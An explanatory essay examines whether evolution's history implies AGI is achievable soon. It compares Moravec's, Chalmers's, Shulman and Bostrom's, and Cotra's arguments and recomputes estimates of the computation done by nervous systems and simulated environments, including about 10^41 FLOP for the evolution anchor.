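# Could computers repeat evolution, and what would that say about when AGI arrives?

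## The argument from evolution to artificial intelligence

The argument from evolution concerns whether, and how soon, people can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. It holds that because natural selection produced human minds without foresight, people, who can plan ahead, should be able to build AGI, either by designing it themselves or by running a search like evolution's on fast enough computers. Versions of the argument go back at least to the 1970s. Forecasters have since tried to quantify it by estimating how much computation evolution amounted to and when anyone could afford that much.

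### Moravec's birds and Chalmers's premises

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, made an early version of this argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), which looked for intelligence that had evolved more than once among animals. The common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates had only a primitive net of nerves, yet octopuses have large brains and good eyes. Moravec describes a filmed octopus that probed a corked bowl with a lobster inside, gave up several times, and finally came back and pulled the cork. Birds do some of their cleverest learning with brain regions that mammals lack. Moravec wrote that evolution's success in producing several such animals under tight constraints should give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He compared this to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before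 anyone built an aeroplane.

Early aviators lacked engines with enough power for their weight, and Moravec thought AI researchers similarly lacked powerful enough computers. He estimated that the machines of his day were a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems, and thought electronics could close the gap in a decade. He based his date on this hardware forecast, and used evolution only as a reason to be confident that machine intelligence was achievable.

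Moravec later softened his timing. In the 1978 version of *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he expected success in about the time that other technologies have taken. He also stated his underlying assumption that designing an equal to something that evolved cannot be impossibly difficult. This is hard to dispute if it means only that such a design is possible, but it was plainly false if it meant that current technology could match whatever evolved, since no laboratory in 1978 could build a bacterium. Most of the later debate concerns how much the possibility of such a design tells us about how soon it will be achieved.

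*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note in the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, shares Moravec's general optimism but not his reasons. According to the note, there was no guarantee that the ideas of the time would yield human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. It also remarks that evolution apparently spent most of its time on simple organisms, perhaps on cells that had not yet evolved sex. This matters a good deal when estimating how much work evolution did.

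The flight analogy has critics. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a Center on Long-Term Risk essay that defends the analogy, includes the complaint that birds took billions of generations to evolve, so engineers might have had to breed flying machines by trial and error too. Engineers didn't have to, but flight is a single case, and people pick it because it worked out. By contrast, nobody has yet built a machine that copies itself from raw materials, which any bacterium can do.

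In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and the second is that if evolution produced it, then we can produce AI before long. He concluded that there will be AI before long, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops us. By "AI" he meant a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "before long" he meant within centuries. Human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he gave it better than even odds before 2100.

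Chalmers himself noted that a critic can deny that evolution produced intelligence, or can hold that it did so in a way we cannot reproduce, whether with help from a higher intelligence, through a nonmechanical process, over a history too complex to duplicate, or by enormous luck. In response, he added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise easier to accept, but partly by shifting objections to the first, because anyone who thinks evolution needed extraordinary luck will now reject the claim that it worked nonmiraculously. The added words do not address the objection that evolution's history is too complex to duplicate.

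Commentators pressed Chalmers on both complexity and luck. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he told the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky that artificial evolution need only resemble the history of life closely enough to produce an intelligent system, and may take quite a different route. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument here, but said he would be surprised if complexity delayed engineers for centuries. He had little to add to what commentators had said about luck. He ended by giving the evolutionary argument "a secondary role", behind the argument that we will one day simulate a human brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour.

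### Shulman and Bostrom's two versions

The commentators who raised the problem of luck were Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, noticed that Moravec and Chalmers had left the method open. That intelligence evolved shows that an evolutionary search is one way to produce it. It does not show that this is the easiest way, or the way engineers will take. So they wrote out two arguments. The argument from problem difficulty runs as follows:

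1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolutionary processes, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers to build human-level machine intelligence.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

The conclusion is that engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before long, by whatever method. The argument from evolutionary algorithms has the same first two premises and then goes its own way:

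1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. Before long we will have computers fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as nature carried out in our evolutionary past.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms concludes that evolutionary programs will before long match some of evolution's results, including human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom treat the first premise as established and are willing to grant that engineers soon do what is not extremely difficult. Three premises remain: the non-hardness premise, which both arguments share; the engineering premise in the argument from problem difficulty; and the computing premise in the argument from evolutionary algorithms.

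### Selection as a search procedure

Thinking of evolution as a search makes it easier to see what "non-hard" means. Organisms vary, offspring inherit much of what made their parents different, and some of those differences help them leave more offspring. Useful differences accumulate over many generations. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that works the same way. It makes a batch of candidate solutions, scores each one, keeps the best, produces altered copies and combinations of them, and starts again with the new batch.

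The fitness function is the test that scores the candidates. In nature, an organism's score is the number of descendants it leaves, but on a computer a programmer has to choose the test. Shulman and Bostrom point out that running it typically takes more computation than any other part of the procedure. A program that evolves bridge designs can calculate how much load each design bears, but one that evolves minds plausibly has to let each candidate brain develop, learn and act before scoring it.

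Such a search succeeds only if there are useful intermediate steps, because evolution cannot have tried every possibility. A stretch of DNA a hundred letters long has about 10^60 possible sequences, while Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. Moravec had made the same point about design in general. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts, but a designer can avoid most of that growth by finishing small subassemblies and then joining them. For example, thirty parts with ten options each allow 10^30 combinations, but if the parts can be settled three at a time, ten rounds of a thousand trials are enough.

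In the case Shulman and Bostrom call non-hard, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human brains, so most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In their contrasting case, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. We cannot infer which case is ours from the mere existence of humans, because the inhabitants of a planet where such intelligence evolved would observe that it had evolved there in either case (an observation selection effect).

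### Where the two arguments are weakest

The engineering premise in the argument from problem difficulty needs independent support. Evolution had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, so a problem that was not hard for evolution might still be too hard for a few thousand researchers. The premise therefore depends on human engineers being good at finding shortcuts, and Shulman and Bostrom observe that nothing in the history of life shows this. They also note that someone confident enough in engineers would expect them to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for blind search, and so would not need the appeal to evolution. The argument is therefore most useful to people who think engineers can probably match evolution but doubt they could solve a problem that evolution could solve only by luck.

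The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies less on engineers and far more on computing power. Chalmers thought that the main obstacle to AI was software, since nobody had found the right algorithms, and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide to when AI would arrive. But with enough computation, an evolutionary search would find the right algorithm, so hardware trends could help predict the date if we knew how much computation the search needed.

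Forecasters measure computation in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. FLOP is a total count of these operations, and FLOP/s is the number per second, which older papers, including Shulman and Bostrom's, write as FLOPS. The Japanese K computer, which Shulman and Bostrom give as the most powerful of their day, ran at about 10^16 FLOP/s. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the K computer could do about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. Forecasters express large differences in orders of magnitude, which are factors of ten, so 10^23 is seven orders of magnitude above 10^16.

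Shulman and Bostrom's upper bound on the computation needed to repeat evolution exceeded what a century of Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power, would supply. A better search could need much less computation than nature's, but they could not say how much less. For all they knew, the reduction might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and the argument might need as many as 30. They doubted that such reductions would make the computing premise hold. Without that premise, they wrote, one has to fall back on the argument from problem difficulty, which avoids these calculations but still needs the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve.

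### Possibility, bound and estimate

People use the evolutionary argument to support three different conclusions, and often slide from one to another.

The most modest conclusion from evolution is that AGI is possible. This follows if evolution was a physical process and nothing about the minds it produced depends on living tissue. Even if only one planet in 10^1000 ever produced minds like ours, ours did, so such minds can exist. But we can't infer from this whether AGI will arrive in five years or five thousand.

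A stronger conclusion is that AGI needs no more computation than repeating evolution would take, provided the repetition would work. This upper bound has to cover everything the repetition requires, including the computation used in failed runs if a typical run would fail.

The most ambitious conclusion is that AGI will take roughly as much computation as evolution used. This estimate assumes that human search methods will be neither much better nor much worse than natural selection, and the fact that natural selection produced intelligence does not by itself support that assumption.

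Whether a figure is a central estimate or an upper bound affects the dates in a forecast. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the funder Open Philanthropy, forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Its "evolution anchor" is an estimate of the computation done by all nervous systems from the first neurons to modern humans, about 10^41 FLOP. If that is a central estimate of what is needed, a project that can afford exactly 10^41 FLOP has about an even chance of having enough. If it is a true upper bound, the project certainly has enough, but projects may already have had enough for decades. An upper bound therefore gives the latest date for having enough computation, but not the probability of having enough in any earlier year.

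Corrections also affect estimates and upper bounds differently. Suppose the figure should be five orders of magnitude higher. At the pace Shulman and Bostrom quote for ordinary computers, one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, an estimated arrival date moves about 33 years later. An upper bound only becomes looser, so someone who expects AGI to need a hundred-billionth of the computation has no reason to change their mind. When large numbers from evolution are only upper bounds, they are therefore no evidence that AGI is far away, and are mostly relevant to the view that it must be even further away.

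Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, connect the evolution anchor with the report's upper bound and call it the most conservative of the anchors, yet Cotra's forecast also gives it some weight as a guess at the real requirement. Scott Alexander, in his essay *Biological Anchors*, describes a similar shift in how Cotra treats her assumption that one large training run produces the transformative system. She treats this scenario as a useful upper bound, mentions reasons to see it as a lower bound, and settles on using it as a central estimate. In his 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander judged that the report's headline date, around the 2050s, now seemed implausibly late. That judgment counts against the report's central estimate but not against the claim that 10^41 FLOP would be enough.

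Moravec's later estimate leaves out evolution. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) compared the human retina with computer vision programs that do a similar job, credited it with 1,000 million instructions per second, and multiplied by 100,000 because the whole brain is that much larger. The result is the computing power needed to run an already designed mind. Finding the design through evolution can take far more computation.

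### The quantities a forecast needs

To get from evolution to a computation requirement one needs five quantities, which fit together roughly like this:

C ≈ (N + E) × L / (S × H)

C is the total computation needed. N is the computation that nervous systems performed over evolutionary history, and E is the extra computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which evolution did not have to simulate. L, for luck, is the average number of Earth-sized attempts needed for one success, so it is close to 1 if intelligence is non-hard and impractically large if it is hard. S is the factor by which a better search reduces the computation. Shulman and Bostrom's range for S, 5 to 25 orders of magnitude, alone would change C by a factor of 10^20.

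The last quantity, H, is the head start, the factor saved in the search because genes or culture already hold part of the answer. Cotra's report addresses the genetic part with a "genome anchor". According to a textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, this anchor gives the AI system as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes, on the assumption that evolution optimised some critical ability the system will also need. On culture, Moravec wrote in 1976 that modern man was probably not the most individually intelligent animal, and that people owe their position to knowledge they exchange and build up faster than genes can change. The note in McCarthy's files contains a one-line reply that modern man probably is the most individually intelligent animal. If Moravec was right, much of what an educated adult can do did not come from natural selection, so a rerun of evolution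 would not have to find it.

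## How much computation nervous systems have done

Forecasters have estimated N, the computation that nervous systems performed over evolutionary history, in three ways: by counting neurons, by counting animals, and by calculating how much computation sunlight could have powered. The published answers are hard to compare because some are rates and others are totals. Repeating the multiplication in two of the calculations also gives results different from the published ones.

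### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom start their count with the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago. They leave out earlier life because an engineer whose machines run on electricity doesn't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells. This excludes most of the organisms that have ever lived. The world today holds 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without a nucleus) but only about 10^19 insects. The count starts too late if Eric Baum, whose count of all creatures appeared earlier, is right that some of the relevant progress is older than neurons. He thinks the way genomes are organised may itself make evolution's search easier.

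The estimate of 10^19 insects comes from a source published in 1952. Shulman and Bostrom give every insect the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, which is deliberately generous. A honeybee has almost a million and an ant about 250,000, but most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Their estimate is therefore 10^24 insect neurons, which they multiply by ten to account for copepods (tiny crustaceans), birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, for a total of 10^25. Before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, so humans had less than a ten-millionth of the total.

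The computation needed to simulate one neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. Shulman and Bostrom list four levels of detail, and the table applies each to 10^25 neurons over a billion years. They state their answer as the computer speed needed to replay those billion years in one year, which is in the third column. The last column gives the total number of operations, which is the same however long the replay takes.

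| Type of model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year replay | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Extremely simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model (realistic electrical behaviour) | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

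The top of this range matches the 10^44 FLOP/s that Shulman and Bostrom published, but the bottom differs from their 10^31. The correct result from their own inputs is 10^34. For the total to be 10^31, each neuron would have to perform a thousandth of an operation per second, a thousand times less than in their least demanding model. One guess is that they subtracted the three orders of magnitude for high-level models twice, which would produce exactly 10^31.

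Correcting the slip supports their claim that even a century of Moore's law would not close the gap between evolution and the K computer. At the pace they assume, a century adds 15 orders of magnitude to the K computer's 10^16 FLOP/s, which makes 10^31. That would be just about enough to reach the published low end, but the recomputed low end is 18 orders of magnitude above the K computer and would take about 120 years to reach.

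### What one brain computes in a second

The most demanding neuron models require ten orders of magnitude more computation than the least demanding. Counting insects more accurately would not narrow that range, so it is more useful to ask how much detail a model needs. Carlsmith's *New report on how much computational power it takes* addresses this question for the human brain. He consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP/s a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain does, which can be far fewer than it would need to imitate the brain's biology.

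The full report, published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), uses four methods. The first estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. The second, the functional method, starts with the computation machines need to do the job of one part of the brain and scales that up to the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. The third calculates a maximum from the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics, and the fourth works from the brain's communication bandwidth.

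The mechanistic method estimates the brain's computation from the number of signals its synapses pass. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), drawing on Carlsmith's work, says the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, and that each passes a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. That makes between 10^13 and 2 × 10^15 signals a second. If a computer can handle each signal with one or a few operations, the brain does the equivalent of roughly 10^13 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

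Cotra's central figure is 10^15 FLOP/s, which *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* describes as roughly Carlsmith's median. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the estimates Carlsmith reports span more than nine orders of magnitude, from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21. Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as how much a synapse's internal chemistry matters to behaviour. The physicist David Wolpert was more pessimistic about making such estimates. The notes of his interview with Carlsmith, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), record his view that we are "basically clueless" about how the brain's computation works.

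### Counting worms

Cotra's evolution anchor multiplies three numbers:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

She counts time from the first neurons, which she dates to about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16. For the other two inputs, she treats the average animal as a nematode, a kind of tiny worm, and assumes that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any moment. The median in her report is therefore 10^41 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the same number, as do Ahuja and Schmidt. Some discussions of the anchors put evolution at 10^45 FLOP, but that figure fits a different calculation by Ege Erdil, described below.

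Nematodes dominate the estimate because there are so many of them. At 10^15 FLOP/s, one human brain does as much computation as 10^11 nematodes, but before farming there were about 10^14 nematodes for every person, so together they did about a thousand times as much as humanity. Today's eight billion people nearly match them, at 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s against 10^25, but the human population has been this large for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. If the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived each had 30 years of brain activity, their brains have done about 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of the total.

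Insects might perform as much computation as the worms. The best-studied nematode, *C. elegans*, has about 300 neurons, so 10^4 FLOP/s per worm means about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. At the same rate, 10^19 insects with as many neurons as a fruit fly would perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s, three times as much as the worms. If most insects have only a few thousand neurons, they would perform about a tenth as much as the worms. Either way, the total for worms and insects is within a factor of ten of Cotra's estimate.

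Since the three inputs are simply multiplied together, a tenfold error in any of them is a tenfold error in the result, but they are not equally uncertain:

- **Time** hardly matters. Starting the clock a billion years ago, as Shulman and Bostrom do, gives 3 × 10^16 seconds and so roughly triples the answer.
- **Population** matters somewhat more. Cotra works from a range of 10^20 to 10^22 nematodes, which would put the total between 10^40 and 10^42 FLOP.
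- **Computation per animal** matters most. Charging 1,000 FLOP/s for each of a worm's neurons, the price of Shulman and Bostrom's extremely simple model, multiplies the total by 30. If the figure for a worm is as uncertain as the one for a human brain, the total could be anywhere from 10^38 to nearly 10^48.

The total also depends on which animals are counted. Cotra describes the worm as the "average ancestor", but hardly any of the nematodes alive at a given time left human descendants. The anchor covers every branch of the animal family tree, and a count of only the line that led to humans would be much smaller. Suppose our ancestors together did as much computation as ten million modern human brains at every moment since the first neurons. That is surely too high for most of the period, but the total would still be only 10^38 FLOP, a thousandth of the anchor. Leaving out the other branches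 entirely would also be wrong, because they shaped our ancestors as predators, prey, parasites and competitors. But in a rerun they would be part of the environment, and an engineer might find substitutes for them that need much less computation.

### How much computation sunlight could have powered

Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster, estimated an upper limit on this computation without counting animals. Computation uses energy, nearly all the energy available to life on Earth's surface comes from the Sun, and physics sets a minimum amount of energy for one basic step of computation. Dividing the available energy by that minimum gives the maximum number of steps nervous systems could have done.

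The step in question is erasing a bit. A memory cell that may hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves one. The lost information has to go somewhere, and it leaves as heat. Landauer's principle gives the smallest possible amount:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins. Erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules at 300 K, about the temperature of a warm day, and a hundredth of that at 3 K, close to the temperature of empty space. Computers that never erase anything could in theory avoid this minimum, but no one suggests that animals work this way.

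Ahuja and Schmidt set out Erdil's calculation in stages. Earth has about 4 × 10^24 joules a year to spend, and at the 3 K price that would pay for about 10^47 bit erasures a year. Erdil then reduces this figure for four reasons:

- One floating-point operation probably takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures, which removes 2 to 3 orders of magnitude.
- Real physical systems are much less efficient than the Landauer limit allows, which removes 4 to 5.
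- Most of the energy Earth receives has nothing to do with evolution, which removes 2 to 3.
- Earth's surface is at about 300 K and not 3 K, which removes 2.

The reductions add up to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude, leaving 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil settles on 10^36, which comes to 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, he calls this total "sufficiently big to be safe". That slightly overstates how safe it is, because a cautious upper bound would use the smallest reduction in every case, which gives 10^46 FLOP.

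The human brain provides a test of two of these reductions. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), which covers the physicist's discussion of the Landauer limit with Carlsmith, calculates that a brain running on about 20 watts can erase at most about 10^22 bits a second. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs one useful operation for every 10^7 erasures that physics would permit. Erdil's allowances for erasures per operation and for inefficiency together come to between 10^6 and 10^8, which fits the brain well.

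People disagree about how much of that factor of 10^7 is waste. A commenter under Erdil's post argues that brains are near the practical limit, because any real computer consists mostly of wiring, and moving signals along wires takes energy too. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes this analysis. The dispute matters less than it seems for a count of evolution's computation, because the count depends on how many useful operations a brain gets from a joule. That number is the same whether or not the rest of the energy use was avoidable.

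### Ahuja and Schmidt's lower figures

Ahuja and Schmidt sought a tighter bound than the Landauer limit provides by using human energy use per operation instead. *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, the spreadsheet that accompanies their report, describes two versions. The brain version divides the power a brain uses by the FLOP/s it performs. The caloric version divides the energy in all the food a person eats by the FLOP their brain performs. Both versions calculate total computation by dividing the energy in the system by the energy per FLOP. They argue that a human turns energy into computation more efficiently than the average joule of sunlight does, since most sunlight falls on rock and water or never reaches the ground, so applying human efficiency to all of it should give an upper bound.

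The reasoning is sound, but the results are puzzling because they are much lower than the described inputs imply. Ahuja and Schmidt report upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 FLOP for the brain version and 2 × 10^40 for the caloric version, both a little below Cotra's 10^41. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, or 1.7 × 10^33 joules over 10^16 seconds. A 20-watt brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s does 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, which gives 9 × 10^46 FLOP for the brain version. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on 97 watts, and the same calculation gives 2 × 10^46 for the caloric version.

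So the published upper bounds are about a million times too low for the method described. The best guesses are lower still, and both are exactly a billion times smaller than the results of the multiplication above, done with more digits. The best guess is 8.67 × 10^37 rather than 8.67 × 10^46 for the brain version, and 1.79 × 10^37 rather than 1.79 × 10^46 for the caloric version. The gap could be a mistake, from counting one year of sunlight instead of a billion, or a deliberate allowance for energy that evolution never used. Such an allowance appears in neither the report nor the formulas in the spreadsheet's overview. Ahuja and Schmidt do mention reflection and atmospheric absorption, but these remove 23% and 29% of sunlight, only about half in total.

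It would be unfair to make too much of this, because Ahuja and Schmidt did the work part-time over two months, and the summary they later posted carries a warning that it may not be fully fact-checked. But their method, calculated as described, gives an upper bound between 10^46 and 10^47, which is looser than Erdil's. Lowering an upper bound from 10^41 to 2 × 10^40 based on their work, as the report suggests some readers might, would therefore be a mistake.

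### What the agreement between the methods is worth

Erdil remarked that his number was not very different from Cotra's. The two are four orders of magnitude apart, which counts as close in this field. The recomputed low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3 × 10^41 FLOP, is even closer to Cotra's number.

The agreement between Shulman and Bostrom's low-end estimate and Cotra's total is not much evidence for either. The two match because both credit the world's animals with 10^25 FLOP/s. Cotra assumes 10^21 worms at 10^4 FLOP/s each, while Shulman and Bostrom assume 10^25 neurons at 1 FLOP/s each. Their guesses about how much a neuron computes differ, and their different neuron counts happen to offset this. If Shulman and Bostrom had used the simplest model of a single neuron instead of a model of whole groups of neurons, their estimate would have been a thousand times larger, and nothing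 in the biology of worms or insects favors either model.

The thermodynamic calculation is more independent, since it uses no animal counts. But it gives only a maximum, so falling below it shows only that an estimate is possible. Calculating the power that Cotra's figure implies makes the comparison more informative. At the efficiency of a human brain, 10^25 FLOP/s takes 2 × 10^11 watts, about a millionth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. That share is believable. It would result, for instance, if plants and algae captured a thousandth of the sunlight, animals obtained a hundredth of what these captured, and nervous systems used a tenth of what animals obtained. These fractions are only illustrative, and worms' nervous systems may be much less efficient than human brains. Still, a total of 10^41 FLOP easily passes this test, while 10^46 would fail because nervous systems would have to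 use about a tenth of all sunlight reaching Earth.

The same test shows that the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 4 × 10^51 FLOP, can't be the amount of computation nervous systems have done. At a brain's efficiency, that much computation would take tens of thousands of times more energy than the Earth has received from the Sun since the first neurons. The figure is instead the computation a digital computer would need to simulate neurons in great physical detail, which can far exceed the work the neurons do for the animal. Ahuja and Schmidt similarly note of their own method that simulating a natural process may take more energy than the process itself, so a limit on what happened on Earth does not necessarily limit what a simulation of it would require.

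A reasonable central estimate for the useful computation nervous systems have done is about 10^41 FLOP, with several orders of magnitude of uncertainty either way. Anything above 10^47 FLOP is very hard to defend. A rerun of evolution that had to copy the biology of each neuron could require far more computation, even before simulating bodies and surroundings.

### Whether neural activity is the right thing to count

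All three calculations measure operations, but natural selection acts on whole lives. However much computation a worm's nervous system does, the worm contributes to the search only through the number of offspring it leaves.

Cotra's anchor does not depend on how quickly animals breed, but the number of rounds of selection does. *C. elegans* can go from egg to egg in three or four days, about 3 × 10^5 seconds. If all of Cotra's worms bred at this pace, her 10^41 FLOP would consist of about 3 × 10^31 lives, each involving 3 × 10^9 operations. If they took a year instead, there would be a hundredth as many lives, each with a hundred times as many operations. The total would still be 10^41 FLOP, but evolution would have had a hundredth as many rounds of selection.

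The best argument for counting operations is that testing a candidate brain means running it, so the count measures how much computation the tests require. On this view, generation time matters because it determines how many tests a given amount of computation allows, but the total is still measured in FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom accept this as a starting point, which is why they count neurons and not organisms. They add that an adequate test could plausibly take far fewer operations than simulating every neuron throughout an animal's life. A worm does much the same thing most of the time, so a programmer who had simulated the first hour might not need to simulate the remaining three days.

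Much of the activity also had little to do with the search for intelligence. Selection on worms mostly favoured traits useful to worms, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of evolution consists of contests between immune systems and parasites, which an engineer would skip. On the other hand, a tally of neural activity misses the variety of brain designs that evolution could reach. In a review of Cotra's report, summarised by Ahuja and Schmidt, Jennifer Lin suggests measuring the size of that space of designs and then asking how much computation different algorithms would need to search it. This would fit the argument better, but she thinks the space is larger than the one that 2020 algorithms cover, in ways nobody yet knows how to specify, and she gives no estimate.

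Modern AI gives a more practical reason for doubt. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is as many operations as Cotra's worms perform in two seconds. If the operations were equivalent, they observe, GPT-4 should be about as capable as whatever two seconds of worm evolution could produce. A commenter under Erdil's post concluded from the success of deep learning that the evolution anchor was too improbable to deserve further attention. Someone replied that the figure was meant only as an upper bound.

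The commenter's criticism still applies to anyone who uses 10^41 FLOP as an estimate. Neural networks learn by calculating which way to adjust every parameter for each batch of examples, whereas natural selection gets a single result from an entire life. There is no reason to expect an operation in one process to produce as much progress as an operation in the other. GPT-4 also had the advantage of learning from text written by people, which worms did not have.

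## What bodies and environments would add

The figure of 10^41 FLOP covers only the computation done by nervous systems. Worms also had bodies, soil to crawl through and bacteria to eat, none of which had to be computed. A computer rerunning evolution would have to simulate whatever part of this its animals need, and that computation is E in the formula for the total requirement. If E is small compared with the computation in nervous systems, 10^41 FLOP may still be enough. If E is millions of times larger, 10^41 FLOP would cover less than a millionth of the total.

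### Sempere's objection and Lin's missing parts

In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), the forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that Cotra had counted the neurons but left out their environment. What a neuron does depends on what the animal senses, so a simulation has to compute the stimuli too. He compared this to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which needed a simulated board as well as a network to choose moves. Alexey Guzey, who reviewed the post, agreed that counting only the neurons that fire probably saves orders of magnitude of computation, but pointed out that nobody can know which neurons should fire without computing the environment.

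The objection mattered to Sempere because he accepted the rest of the argument. He thought a literal rerun of evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as people, so he found the anchor forceful even though Cotra gave it only 10% of the weight in her forecast. The blog Cold Takes similarly places the anchor at the "high end" of what might be necessary and predicts that this much computation will become affordable this century.

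Jennifer Lin raised a broader version of the problem in *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, also from 2022. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, she thinks a rerun needs three things that Cotra's figure omits: a complex environment that mimics Earth's, a space of possible brain designs like the one evolution searched, and enough of a body, with sensors and limbs, to connect each brain to the environment. Given the state of virtual reality, she does not expect simulated worlds to delay progress towards transformative AI. She thinks running them could take a significant fraction of the total computation, but gives no number. Even if the environment took 90% of the computation, the requirement would be ten times the anchor, which is a mild correction by the standards of this subject.

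### One shared world or one for each animal

Sempere's cheapest example of a world is Minecraft, a video game in which players explore and build in a landscape made of blocks. The recommended computer for it can do about 500 billion operations a second. Ahuja and Schmidt multiply this by the length of evolutionary history:

5 × 10^11 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 5 × 10^27 FLOP

For a more realistic world, they base their estimate on the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer that ran a model of the global atmosphere. Running at its top speed of 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s for 10^16 seconds, it would perform about 4 × 10^29 FLOP. They describe both results as covering a billion years, but the 10^16 seconds is Cotra's rounded figure, and a full billion years would triple both results. Either way, the addition is negligible compared with 10^41 FLOP.

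The atmospheric figure is too high for the simulation it describes. The model used about 4 × 10^16 FLOP to simulate a day of weather in 1,518 seconds, which is roughly 5 × 10^11 FLOP for each simulated second. At that rate, simulating an atmosphere takes about as much compute as running Minecraft. Sempere also mentions a newer weather computer that runs at 60 petaFLOPS, or 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Running it at full speed for all 10^16 seconds would add 6 × 10^32 FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of the anchor.

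All of these sums assume that one machine can serve every animal on Earth. But a Minecraft computer shows its world to one player, and Cotra's estimate has 10^21 worms alive at once. Giving each of them a Minecraft computer changes the answer completely:

10^21 animals × 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 5 × 10^48 FLOP

This is 50 million times the anchor. Misha Yagudin, who discussed the problem with Sempere, suggested a way to judge such errors. An environment that adds 10% to the computation is within the model's precision. One that takes as much computation as the neurons is concerning, ten times as much means the estimate was a mistake, and 10^10 times as much is a disaster. On this scale, a single shared world is within the model's precision, while a separate world for each animal falls between a mistake and a disaster.

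| What the computer simulates besides neurons | Added FLOP | Multiple of 10^41 |
|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft world | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^-14 |
| One atmosphere, with the Earth Simulator at top speed throughout | 4 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^-12 |
| One atmosphere, with a 60-petaFLOPS machine throughout | 6 × 10^32 | 6 × 10^-9 |
| A 10^12 FLOP/s computer for every 100 square metres of Earth | 5 × 10^40 | 0.5 |
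| A Minecraft computer for every animal | 5 × 10^48 | 5 × 10^7 |

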